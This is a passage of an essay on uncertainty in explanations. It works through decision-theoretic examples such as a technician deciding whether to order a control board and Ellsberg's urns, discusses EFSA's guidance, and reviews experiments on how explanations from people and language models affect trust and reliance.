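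Braun and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the model's internal states, token by token, which avoids repeated runs. Their method aims to recognise unreliable predictions, so the result doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful. They also note that text length may explain some of the success of earlier uncertainty estimates. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering* (2025) offers uncertainty estimates with a statistical guarantee, even when medical questions contain irrelevant or garbled details. Such a guarantee is only as useful as the standard it refers to. If the standard is what an expert would accept as a good explanation, for example, the guarantee doesn't cover whether the explanation describes the model.

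Hint tests measure one kind of unfaithfulness as a rate over many planted hints. An acknowledgement rate of 70% doesn't mean that this applicant's letter has a 70% chance of being complete. Hempel's problem of the reference class arises again here, because nobody planted a hint in her file, and whatever influenced the model may resemble the test's hints closely or hardly at all.

For her case, the bank can measure something narrower, the effect of her debt on the recommendation. It can set the debt in her file to 30% of income, leave everything else unchanged, and ask the model for 30 recommendations on each version. Suppose the model refuses 28 times with the real debt and 3 times with the lower one. The difference is 83 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 62 to 91, so her debt clearly affected the recommendation. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation,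 with 5 to 15 such experiments, at one or two dollars. The interval applies to the effect of changing her debt, so it would be the same whether or not the letter had mentioned debt. Finding the influence of her postcode would take another experiment, and someone at the bank would first have to think of it.

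## How to act on each kind, and whether every uncertainty should get a number

People usually ask for an explanation because they have to decide something, and the best decision can depend on what kind of uncertainty the explanation has. For example, the technician with the stopped bottling machine suspects the control board and can order a new one now or wait. If the board is at fault, ordering now gains the company 100 euros in production. If it isn't, the company loses 150 euros on the wrong part. Waiting gains and loses nothing.

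If p is the probability that the board is at fault, the expected gain from ordering is

100p − 150(1 − p) = 250p − 150

This is positive when p is above 150/250, or 0.6. The threshold depends only on the stakes, so if a wrong order cost 50 instead of 150, she should order at any probability above 1/3.

| Probability that the board is at fault | Expected gain from ordering | Most that a perfect check is worth |
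|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 75 | 15 |
| 0.67 | 17 | 50 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.39 | −52 | 39 |

The first row is a certain explanation. If she opens the machine and finds the board burnt out, and only one part can have failed, she orders the board and has nothing left to check. If she instead has a measured probability of 0.67 that the board is at fault, ordering is still the better choice, but the expected gain is only 17. A perfect check would let her order only when the board really is at fault. That would raise the expected gain to 67, so she should be willing to pay up to 50 for it. Checking is worth most at the threshold, where ordering and waiting have the same expected gain.

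Most checks are imperfect. If the probability that the board is faulty is 0.67, a test that is right 90% of the time is worth about 38 to her. A test that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing, because even if it found no fault, the probability would fall only to 0.62 and she would still order a new board.

### Acting on a range

Once the technician allowed for causes that nobody had listed, her probability of 0.67 became a range from 0.39 to 0.67. The expected result of ordering is then between a loss of 52 and a gain of 17, so she needs another rule to decide whether to order.

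She could act on her best estimate. If she thinks most unlisted causes would stop the machine slowly, as an oil leak would, she might settle on 0.62. The expected gain is then 5, so she orders. At 0.58 she would wait. This rule always produces a decision, but here the decision depends on a guess about causes nobody has identified.

She could instead guard against the worst case by comparing the worst expected result of each option. Ordering has a worst expected loss of 52 and waiting has a loss of zero, so she waits. In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less cautious rule that gives some weight to the best result and the rest to the worst. Under his rule, she would order only if she gave the best result more than about three quarters of the weight.

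Worst-case rules depend heavily on how wide the chosen range is. If the technician raised the prior for unlisted causes from 0.2 to 0.3, the lowest probability would be 0.30 and the worst result would be a loss of 74. Waiting is safe here only because the example assigns no loss to it. A doctor who withholds treatment until the diagnosis is certain may be choosing the more dangerous option.

The range is more helpful for her other choice, whether to look for more evidence before deciding. A perfect check is worth at least 39 at every probability from 0.39 to 0.67, so if opening the machine costs 30, she should open it whichever of those probabilities is right. But if opening it takes five hours and each idle hour costs 10, the check costs 50, which is worth paying at a probability of 0.6 but not at 0.39. In that case, she can't decide from the range alone whether to check.

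Measuring the missing part can also settle the decision. With the company's records of how often technicians had overlooked the real cause, the board's probability came to 0.65. At that probability, ordering has an expected gain of about 12, and nobody has to choose between a best estimate and a worst case.

### Ellsberg's urns

People have long disagreed about whether it is rational to avoid unknown odds, as the worst-case rule does. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which he thought many reasonable people would not want to follow the standard rules of rational choice, set out by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954. In a simple version, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on.

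Ellsberg's other example uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player bets on the color of one ball drawn from the urn and wins $100 if the bet is right. Many people choose to bet on red rather than black, but many choose "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow".

No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more probable than black, while preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies the opposite. Savage's sure-thing principle rules out this combination. In each pair of bets, a yellow ball pays the same whichever bet the player takes, so the yellow balls should not affect the choice.

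Ellsberg argued that the behaviour was deliberate and followed a simple rule, which combines the best estimate of a bet's value with its worst case. These are the values when both get equal weight:

| Bet | Best estimate | Worst case | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $33 | $33 | $33 |
| Black | $33 | $0 | $17 |
| Black or yellow | $67 | $67 | $67 |
| Red or yellow | $67 | $33 | $50 |

Under the same rule, the technician would not order the board even if her best estimate were 0.62, because the average of a gain of 5 and a loss of 52 is a loss of about 23.

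How strongly people avoid unknown odds is uncertain. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the odds at which people were indifferent between known and unknown bets. They found that aversion to unknown odds was only a secondary phenomenon. Their finding is about how people behave, so it doesn't show whether Ellsberg's players are making a mistake.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue against treating such choices as rational, because doing so leads to behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information. In the urn example, this can happen when a player must choose between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", and someone offers to tell her first whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins either way. If it isn't, she is left to choose between red and black, and she picks red because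 she knows more about its odds. So the information leads her to bet on "red or yellow", the bet she liked less at the start. If she foresees this, she will refuse the information even though it is free.

Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these results come from trade-offs that arise naturally when the odds are unknown. In the example, the information harms the player only because she can change her bet after hearing it. If she could commit to "black or yellow" beforehand, hearing the answer would do her no harm.

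The reply makes the behaviour understandable, but a rule that can lead someone to refuse free evidence is a poor guide for an investigation, where more evidence is often the best way to narrow a wide range. The objection is weaker when no more evidence is coming, for example if the technician has to decide before the supplier closes for the holidays.

### The case for a number

Bayesians such as Savage think that people who act under uncertainty are already using probabilities. With the technician's stakes, ordering makes sense only if the probability is above 0.6, and waiting only if it is below. An observer could narrow down the probability she acts on by varying the stakes. If she stated it, her colleagues could question it.

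This argument assumes that her choices fit some set of probabilities, but Ellsberg's players show that people's choices don't always fit one. So Bayesians also have to show that choices that don't fit are irrational, and this is why the examples about refusing information matter so much to the dispute.

A more practical worry is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Someone who has seen a coin land heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses may give heads a probability of 0.5, and so may someone who has never seen the coin. One proposal is to state the number with its *resilience*, which is how far you would expect further evidence to move it. The technician might say, "I'd put it at 0.62, but I'd expect that to move by about 0.2 after an hour with the fault history." She can't say in which direction, because if she expected the number to rise, she should already have raised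 it.

Resilience helps her decide whether to investigate. Suppose the fault history is equally likely to move her probability to 0.82 or to 0.42. At 0.82 she would order, with an expected gain of 55, and at 0.42 she would wait. Her expected gain is then 27.5 if she reads the history first and 5 if she orders now, so reading it is worth 22.5. If the history could only move her to 0.64 or 0.60, her expected gain would be 5 either way, and reading it would be worth nothing. Her best estimate is 0.62 in both cases, so she needs the resilience to tell them apart. But resilience is also a judgement, and it covers only the evidence she can imagine finding.

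The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, favours numbers mainly for practical reasons. Its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) recommends that assessors put a number on the combined effect of as many identified sources of uncertainty as possible and describe the rest in words. Assessors don't have to quantify each source separately.

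The supporting opinion, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018), gives the reasons. Suppose the estimated exposure to a chemical is 10 and the estimated safe dose is 20. An official needs to know whether the real exposure could exceed the safe dose. If the scientists report only "some uncertainty", the official has to guess how much, although the scientists are better placed to judge. Numbers also reveal disagreements among the scientists, who may all accept the phrase "low uncertainty" but mean different things by it.

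In EFSA's approach, a question can have a probability if some procedure could in principle settle a bet on it. People can bet on the final score of a match, but not on whether it will be "a good game". "The board is at fault" passes this test because someone can open the machine and look. The bank's claim that "the model relied mainly on your debt" fails it until the bank defines "mainly", for instance as more than half of the score.

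The opinion also has advice for assessors who feel unable to give a probability that their model is correct. No model is entirely correct, so they should instead judge how far its result might be from the real value. In the bank's case, risk almost certainly doesn't rise in an exactly straight line with debt, so the better question is how far the true contribution of debt might be from 0.30 as a result.

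Some sources of uncertainty will remain without a number. Benford and colleagues want assessors to describe where each of these arises, why they couldn't quantify it and what they have assumed about it. Assessors must not call it "negligible" or "unlikely", because anyone who feels able to use such words has some idea of its size and should include that in the number.

The conclusion then holds only if the assumptions do. In 2008, for example, EFSA reported that exposure to the chemical melamine would exceed the tolerable daily intake in one high-exposure scenario, but said it did not know whether that scenario could occur in Europe. Officials could not tell from this whether the risk was small or large. If an assumption matters that much, the opinion advises assessors to consider reporting the assessment as inconclusive.

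### The case against

Keynes, like Knight, thought that some uncertainties have no calculable probability. In 1937 he said of such matters, "We simply do not know" (quoted in Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*). One difficulty is that unique events have no past cases to count. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) mentions the reply that every event is unique in some way, and that whether it has past cases depends on the reference class someone chooses.

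EFSA's opinion responds to Knight by citing his own book, where he allowed that people could call his "uncertainty" subjective probability. But accepting the term doesn't mean he would have trusted the numbers.

Defenders of *imprecise probabilities*, such as the statistician Peter Walley, represent a belief by a range or set of probabilities instead of a single number. For example, the technician might pay up to 39 cents for a ticket that pays one euro if the board is at fault, and sell the same ticket for no less than 67 cents. Between those prices she would neither buy nor sell. A traditional Bayesian would require her to have a single fair price at which she would either buy or sell.

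This position weakens the argument that choices imply probabilities, because refusing to trade at 50 cents doesn't commit her to any particular number. The standard Bayesian response is to take a weighted average of the two probabilities. If she gives 0.67 a weight of 60% and 0.39 the rest, her probability is 0.56, and she should wait. Critics then ask what justifies 60% rather than 55%, and they can ask the same about any answer she gives.

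The same question applies to the ends of a range, though, since nothing justifies choosing 0.39 over 0.38. A range better reflects that the technician doesn't know what the unlisted causes would do, but it can still depend on a guess, and it more often leaves her without a decision.

The objection about false precision is that a number such as 0.62 can make a guess look like a calculation. Friedman and colleagues quote the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance except greater conviction. For the technician, the expected gain is zero at 0.6 and 25 at 0.7. But this answers Lowenthal only if the events she rates at 0.7 happen more often than those she rates at 0.6, and that needs evidence.

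*Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) makes a different objection, about the use of AI systems by doctors, teachers and lawyers. One of its examples is a patient who keeps returning with vague, changing complaints that might indicate domestic abuse. Tests may justify a 70% probability of a bacterial infection. But the doctor also has to decide what to write in the record and whether to ask about violence at home, given that disclosure could put the patient at risk. More data may not settle these decisions, because informed people can legitimately interpret the same situation differently.

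Delacroix and colleagues call this *hermeneutic uncertainty*, after hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, and distinguish it from a gap in knowledge. Their main question is whether a probability suits the judgement, even if someone could calculate one. They fear that percentages draw attention to what is easy to measure, and that professionals will gradually lose the skill of noticing the rest. Instead of giving a percentage, an AI system could suggest that the patient have more time to talk, or mark which of its comments on a student's essay rest on contested interpretations. They want professional communities, rather than software designers, to decide how systems express such doubts. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) adds that when a system answers without hedging, users may not realise that other readings are possible.

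The doctor's case combines a question of fact, whether someone is hurting the patient, with a question about values, whether the doctor ought to write it down. A probability could help with the first, but the second fails EFSA's betting test. EFSA could agree, since its guidance treats poorly defined questions as unquantifiable.

The remaining difference is over what to do next. EFSA tells assessors to define the question better, but in doing so they can decide the contested part without anyone noticing. Suppose a customer asks whether the bank's refusals are fair to women. The bank could define "fair" as refusal rates within five percentage points of each other and report a 95% probability that it meets this standard. A critic who thinks fairness means ignoring sex has no reason to accept the 95% as an answer. Delacroix and colleagues have a strong point here, but it applies to fewer cases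 than they suggest, because many professional doubts that sound interpretive contain a factual question that someone could settle.

### What evidence on forecasts can settle

Friedman and colleagues tested whether precise numbers carry real information. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts answered 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

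The researchers scored each forecast by its squared error. A 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a category, to imitate someone who uses a few verbal terms, and scored it again. With three equal categories, for instance, an 80% forecast became 83%, and so did a 70% one. If precise numbers were only decoration, rounding them should have done no harm. This was the median increase in error:

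| Forecasters | Seven official intelligence terms | Seven equal categories | Three confidence levels | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding made every group less accurate, so even untrained people's numbers contain information that cruder categories lose. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy, although their percentage losses look large partly because their errors were tiny to begin with. For most people, rounding to seven categories reduced accuracy very little. The evidence against writing "we judge that it was the board", which puts every probability above one half into the same category, is much stronger than the evidence for distinguishing 62% from 63%.

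Rounding probabilities below 14% or above 86% to the middle of their category slightly reduced ordinary forecasters' median error, probably because some of them were overconfident. Critics of false precision are therefore partly right about extreme probabilities.

Real words may lose more than this test shows, because the test assumes that readers take each term to mean the midpoint of its range. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", and he took that to mean the odds were favourable.

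Giving a number also lets other people score the estimate. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* points out that measuring accuracy generally requires clearly described events and numerical probabilities, but most published forecasts are vague about both. If a technician writes "possibly the board" in the log, nobody can later check whether the technician is well calibrated.

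The tournament can't settle the whole dispute. On average, the volunteers made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed, so the results provide little evidence about the distant prospects that worried Keynes. The organisers also chose only questions with answers that judges could later verify, which excludes hermeneutic uncertainty by design. And no forecasting score can show that a rational person must have a single probability, because that depends on what rationality requires.

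The questions were also about the future, whereas most explanations concern something that has already happened. Friedman and colleagues expect precision to be at least as useful for past events, because the world can't change between the judgement and the answer, but they had no data to test this. A repair company could collect some by having its technicians write down, before opening the machine, a probability for each suspected cause and how much they expected it to change. After a few hundred stoppages, the company could check whether rounding the probabilities made them less accurate, and whether the estimates that technicians had called least resilient changed the most.

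## What explanations do to people's confidence and reliance

The technician's calculations help only if her confidence in an explanation roughly matches how likely it is to be right. Most explanations, like the bank's sentence (c), come with no stated uncertainty, so people have to judge for themselves how likely they are to be right. Psychologists have studied these judgments since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have run similar experiments with advice from AI systems, choosing in advance which advice is wrong.

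### Explaining a claim and believing it

In many early experiments, people wrote the explanations themselves. Craig Anderson and Elizabeth Sechler (1986) asked some people to explain why risk-takers would make better firefighters, and others to explain why they would make worse ones. Each group came to believe more strongly in the relationship it had explained.

Derek Koehler reviewed research on explanation and confidence in 1991 and concluded that explaining a hypothesis generally makes people more confident that it is true. He argued that people have to temporarily assume a hypothesis is true to explain it, and that this assumption then affects how they interpret the evidence and what other information they look for. A technician who works out how a faulty board could have stopped a machine suddenly may start to treat the sudden stop as proof of a faulty board, and forget that a bearing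 failure can also cause one.

Nobody in the firefighter task received new evidence, and the two groups' beliefs moved in opposite directions, so at least one group moved away from the truth. Asking people to explain the opposite relationship as well removed most of the effect. The technician could do the same by taking a minute to explain how a bearing might have caused the stop.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

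Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. After writing step-by-step accounts of how some of the devices work, people rated their understanding lower. The first participants were only 16 graduate students at Yale, but the result held for larger groups of undergraduates.

Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and absent for procedures and the plots of films. People therefore seem to overrate their understanding of how things work more than they overrate other kinds of knowledge. One likely reason is that people can easily check whether they know a capital but have no obvious way to tell when an explanation is complete.

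Writing an explanation raised people's confidence that a claim was true in Koehler's experiments, but lowered their confidence in their own understanding in Rozenblit and Keil's. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of confidence. Someone who gets stuck trying to explain a lock discovers a gap in their understanding. Reading a finished explanation doesn't expose such gaps, so an applicant who receives the bank's letter may feel she understands the refusal until she has to describe how her debt led to it.

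### The reliability of the source

People also receive explanations from others, and then it matters who is explaining. In *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, Tešić and Hahn (2023) first gave 130 people five claims, such as that the Black Death ended mostly through quarantines. About half also read a few sentences explaining them, for instance that uninfected people stayed at home. The explanations cited no source, but average confidence in the claims was 70% among people who read them and 59% among those who didn't.

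In later experiments, a named speaker made each claim in a conversation, and the researchers described the speaker as either an expert or a layperson. The largest experiment had 959 participants. Their average confidence in the claims was:

| Speaker | Claim only | Claim and explanation | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 49% | 60% | 11 points |
| Expert | 65% | 70% | 5 points |

A layperson who gave an explanation was almost as convincing as an expert who gave none. In an experiment with 52 people, explaining also raised the speaker's average reliability rating from 45% to 58%, and a statistical analysis attributed about 90% of the explanation's effect on belief to this increase. The 90% estimate is uncertain because the same people rated the claim and the speaker, and already believing the claim may have led them to think better of the speaker. The effect of expertise is better established,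 because the researchers chose at random who would read about an expert.

A rise in belief can be perfectly reasonable, because a good explanation can be evidence. Tešić and Hahn relate their results to a model of source reliability by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and a simplified version shows when belief should rise. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the speaker is either reliable, and always right, or a guesser, who is right half the time. If r is the probability that the speaker is reliable, the probability that the claim is true is

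r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2

Now suppose that reliable speakers can give a good explanation 90% of the time and guessers 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, hearing a good explanation raises r, and with it the probability of the claim:

| Speaker | r before | r after | Claim before | Claim after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Expert | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Belief should rise by 11 points for the layperson and 6 for the expert, much as it did in the experiment. The inputs are invented, so the match shows only that the participants' responses could have been reasonable.

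If guessers could also give a good explanation 90% of the time, hearing one would leave r unchanged, and belief should not rise. An explanation is evidence only if it is harder to produce for a false claim, or harder for an unreliable speaker to produce. People can misjudge this. Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) added irrelevant neuroscience to bad explanations, and non-experts then found them about as satisfying as good explanations without it. Tešić and Hahn suggest that readers took the neuroscience as a sign of an expert source, though anyone can fake that sign.

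These experiments used only explanations that earlier participants had rated as good. A poor explanation might lower belief in both the claim and the speaker. People who already know a subject or have a firm opinion on it change their minds less.

Language models also explain wrong answers fluently, so the fact that a model gave an explanation is weak evidence that its answer is right. Readers benefit mainly from the parts of the explanation they can check.

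### Explanations of AI advice

Researchers who study AI advice look for *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In the best-known early study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews or answer questions from the LSAT, an American law-school admission test, with help from an AI system. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that the study had over 1,500 participants and that those who saw explanations accepted more of the AI's recommendations, including wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that the explanations improved performance no more than simply displaying the AI's confidence did.

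In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the AI's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations written by language models made people follow the predictions more often overall, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, and average accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

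The effect also varies with the style of explanation. *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) tested 659 people on handwritten digits and 665 on reviews. Inductive explanations, which support a conclusion with particular cases, were the most persuasive and led people to accept wrong advice on both tasks. The effects of the other two styles depended on the task and on how uncertain the AI was.

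Explanations can also help a great deal. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, an April 2026 study, also used LSAT questions:

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
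| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | Under 50% | 72.5% |

The figures in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People with the language model's explanations therefore did better than the AI alone, though they missed more than half of its errors. The predicted probabilities, a form of measured uncertainty, did not raise accuracy.

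One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step of an explanation. But Bansal and colleagues found no such gain on the same exam, so the quality of the explanations probably matters too. What the user can see also seems to matter. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), explanations giving a range of values that would change the outcome increased reliance when participants had all the information about a case, but not when key features were hidden.

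Unlike the LSAT study, *Why not both?* (2023) found that uncertainty estimates were enough to improve performance, while explanations improved people's understanding of the model. The results may differ because the studies used different tasks. People can use a probability to see which answers to doubt, which helps if they can find a better answer on their own, and a checkable explanation can help them find one.

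### Longer explanations and higher confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers pick up a language model's uncertainty. In the first part of the study, 122 people read questions with the model's answers and its usual explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. The readers never saw this confidence.

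For each set of estimates, they calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

The models therefore had useful information about which answers to doubt, but their explanations conveyed little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were right more often than they were. The models got only about half of these questions right, because the researchers had deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. In everyday use, where models are right more often, readers with the same level of trust would overestimate them less.

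In the second part, 179 people read explanations of different lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest were a single statement, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Readers' confidence rose with length, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not. They scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the single statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

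The extra words may have suggested that the source knew the subject, as the explanations did in Tešić and Hahn's experiments. That can be a fair inference about a person, because someone who is bluffing usually runs out of things to say. It fails for a language model, which can write 100 words about a wrong answer as easily as about a right one.

Steyvers and colleagues also selected responses whose wording fit the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. Readers' confidence in these responses matched the model's accuracy better. Their answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, probably because few of them knew the subjects. When readers replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they replaced had been right 39% of the time.

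### The false-trust experiment

Steyvers and colleagues gave every reader in the first part an explanation, so they could not show what would have happened without one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, included a comparison without explanations. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight hard problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they judged correctly whether an answer was right.

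All five groups of 25 saw the answers. One group saw nothing else, one also saw the model's full chain of thought, and one saw a summary of it. Another read an argument for the answer that a different model had written afterwards, and the last read arguments for and against it.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 47% |
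| Chain of thought | 75% | 54% | 21 points | 42% |
| Summary of it | 66% | 51% | 15 points | 44% |
| Argument for | 74% | 58% | 16 points | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 41% |

"False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Accepting answers at random would give 50%, so people who saw only the answer did little better than chance.

In Palod and colleagues' study, every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and false trust was highest without any explanation. These results don't support their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, from 54% to 58%. Two-sided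 arguments had the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which fits Anderson and Sechler's finding about explaining the opposite, but the chain of thought gave the same overall accuracy, 60%.

The differences between groups may also be due to chance. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so two groups would have to differ by about 14 points to rule that out, even if all the judgements were independent. The largest difference was 11 points, between 47% and 58%.

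The participants also rated how familiar each problem was. The share of correct judgements was:

| Familiarity | Answer only | Chain of thought | Summary | Argument for | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80% | 64% | 79% | 77% | 62% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47% | 62% | 52% | 61% | 64% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 47% | 59% | 57% | 51% | 57% |

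Explanations helped people who didn't know the answer. People who did know it were most accurate without an explanation, but that result is probably based on few judgements, because the researchers chose problems that participants would find too hard.

People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. Yet they judged answers more accurately when they found it unhelpful, getting 67% right compared with 56%. A confusing chain of thought often came with a wrong answer, so polishing it could remove a useful warning.

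### Explanations with evidence to check

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave participants evidence they could read, whereas those in the false-trust experiment could not check the answers. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and participants could open the two documents behind the verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

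A third of the participants also read an explanation of the verdict, and another third read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. Neither explanation significantly changed how often people used the verdict. They used it 58% of the time with the first explanation, 52% with the second and 54% without an explanation. Overall, people used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

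People read less when they had an explanation. Only 55–57% of them opened every document, compared with 83% of participants without one. They didn't rely noticeably more on wrong verdicts, perhaps because they read the documents when an explanation seemed weak. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, so they may be less likely to check a wrong explanation.

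The low acceptance of wrong verdicts calls for some caution, because doing more research is a safer choice than declaring a verdict wrong. Everyone saw the system's certainty as a percentage, so the experiment tested what explanations add to a stated uncertainty, not what they do without one. Although the researchers had removed the names of the sources, some participants still judged the documents by superficial signs, treating those that contained statistics as more credible.

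### Telling people whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic

Statisticians separate chance variation from lack of knowledge, but users may not respond to the difference. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested this in two experiments on house prices, each with 80 people. Participants first estimated a price, then saw an AI system's range and could revise their estimate. The researchers measured reliance as

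weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The AI's estimate is the middle of its range. Someone who first estimates $300,000, sees an AI estimate of $400,000 and revises that to $350,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

In the first experiment, half of the participants learned that the range reflected unpredictable variation in prices, and the other half learned that it reflected gaps in the AI's knowledge. People relied less on the advice as the range widened. This decline was somewhat steeper for gaps in knowledge, but the source of the uncertainty made no significant difference. With 40 people in each group, the results are compatible both with no difference in steepness and with a decline about twice as steep for gaps in knowledge.

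In the second experiment, all participants saw the range, and half also saw a rating of each source of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight was 0.45 with the ratings and 0.48 without, and the difference was again not significant. An exploratory analysis suggested that people rejected advice more often when one source was rated high.

Participants may have been right to treat the two sources of uncertainty alike. If two ranges are equally wide and equally well calibrated, they are equally good guides to a house's price, whatever the source. The source matters when someone can look for more information, but these participants could only revise their estimates.

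Doctors distinguished between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty when asked how an AI system should respond. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about AI systems that prescribe drugs, described one case of each kind without using the technical terms. In the aleatoric case, 71% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15% wanted the system to abstain. In the epistemic case, 37% wanted the summary and 47% wanted the system to abstain. About 60% said the cases needed fundamentally different approaches. These are stated preferences, so they don't show that doctors would make better decisions with the extra information.

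### Comparing the three kinds directly

No published experiment appears to have compared how people respond to certain, measured and unmeasured explanations of the same thing. Most studies vary whether people see an explanation, or whether they see the uncertainty of the AI's prediction. For example, in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), Newen, Bodemer and colleagues gave 96 people a model's accuracy figures and another 100 the same figures with a visual map of uncertain cases. Both groups saw numbers, so the study could not show how people respond to an explanation without them.

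Wang and colleagues asked participants to judge the quality of wines with help from a model, when some of the chemical measurements were uncertain. Some participants saw ordinary attribution scores, which look exact, and others saw the spread in each score. Seeing the spread helped people understand the system, but they took longer and their decisions didn't improve. People who tolerate uncertainty well made decisions closer to the model's when they saw the spread.

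People's decisions improved when the researchers shifted weight away from uncertain measurements. In one example, they lowered the score for alcohol from 2.5 to 1.3 because the reading was uncertain, and moved some of the difference to other inputs. If only the explanation changes, the model may still depend on the alcohol reading as much as before. People could then make better decisions with a less accurate explanation of the model, so better decisions alone don't show that an explanation is right.

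In the other experiments, people's confidence tended to rise when they received an explanation, when the explanation was longer and when its source seemed expert, and to fall when the text expressed doubt. The bank's sentences (a) and (c) don't differ in any of these cues, so applicants would probably believe them about equally. They might believe (b) less because it includes an interval. But uncertainty cues don't always make people more cautious. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words increased agreement with the AI.

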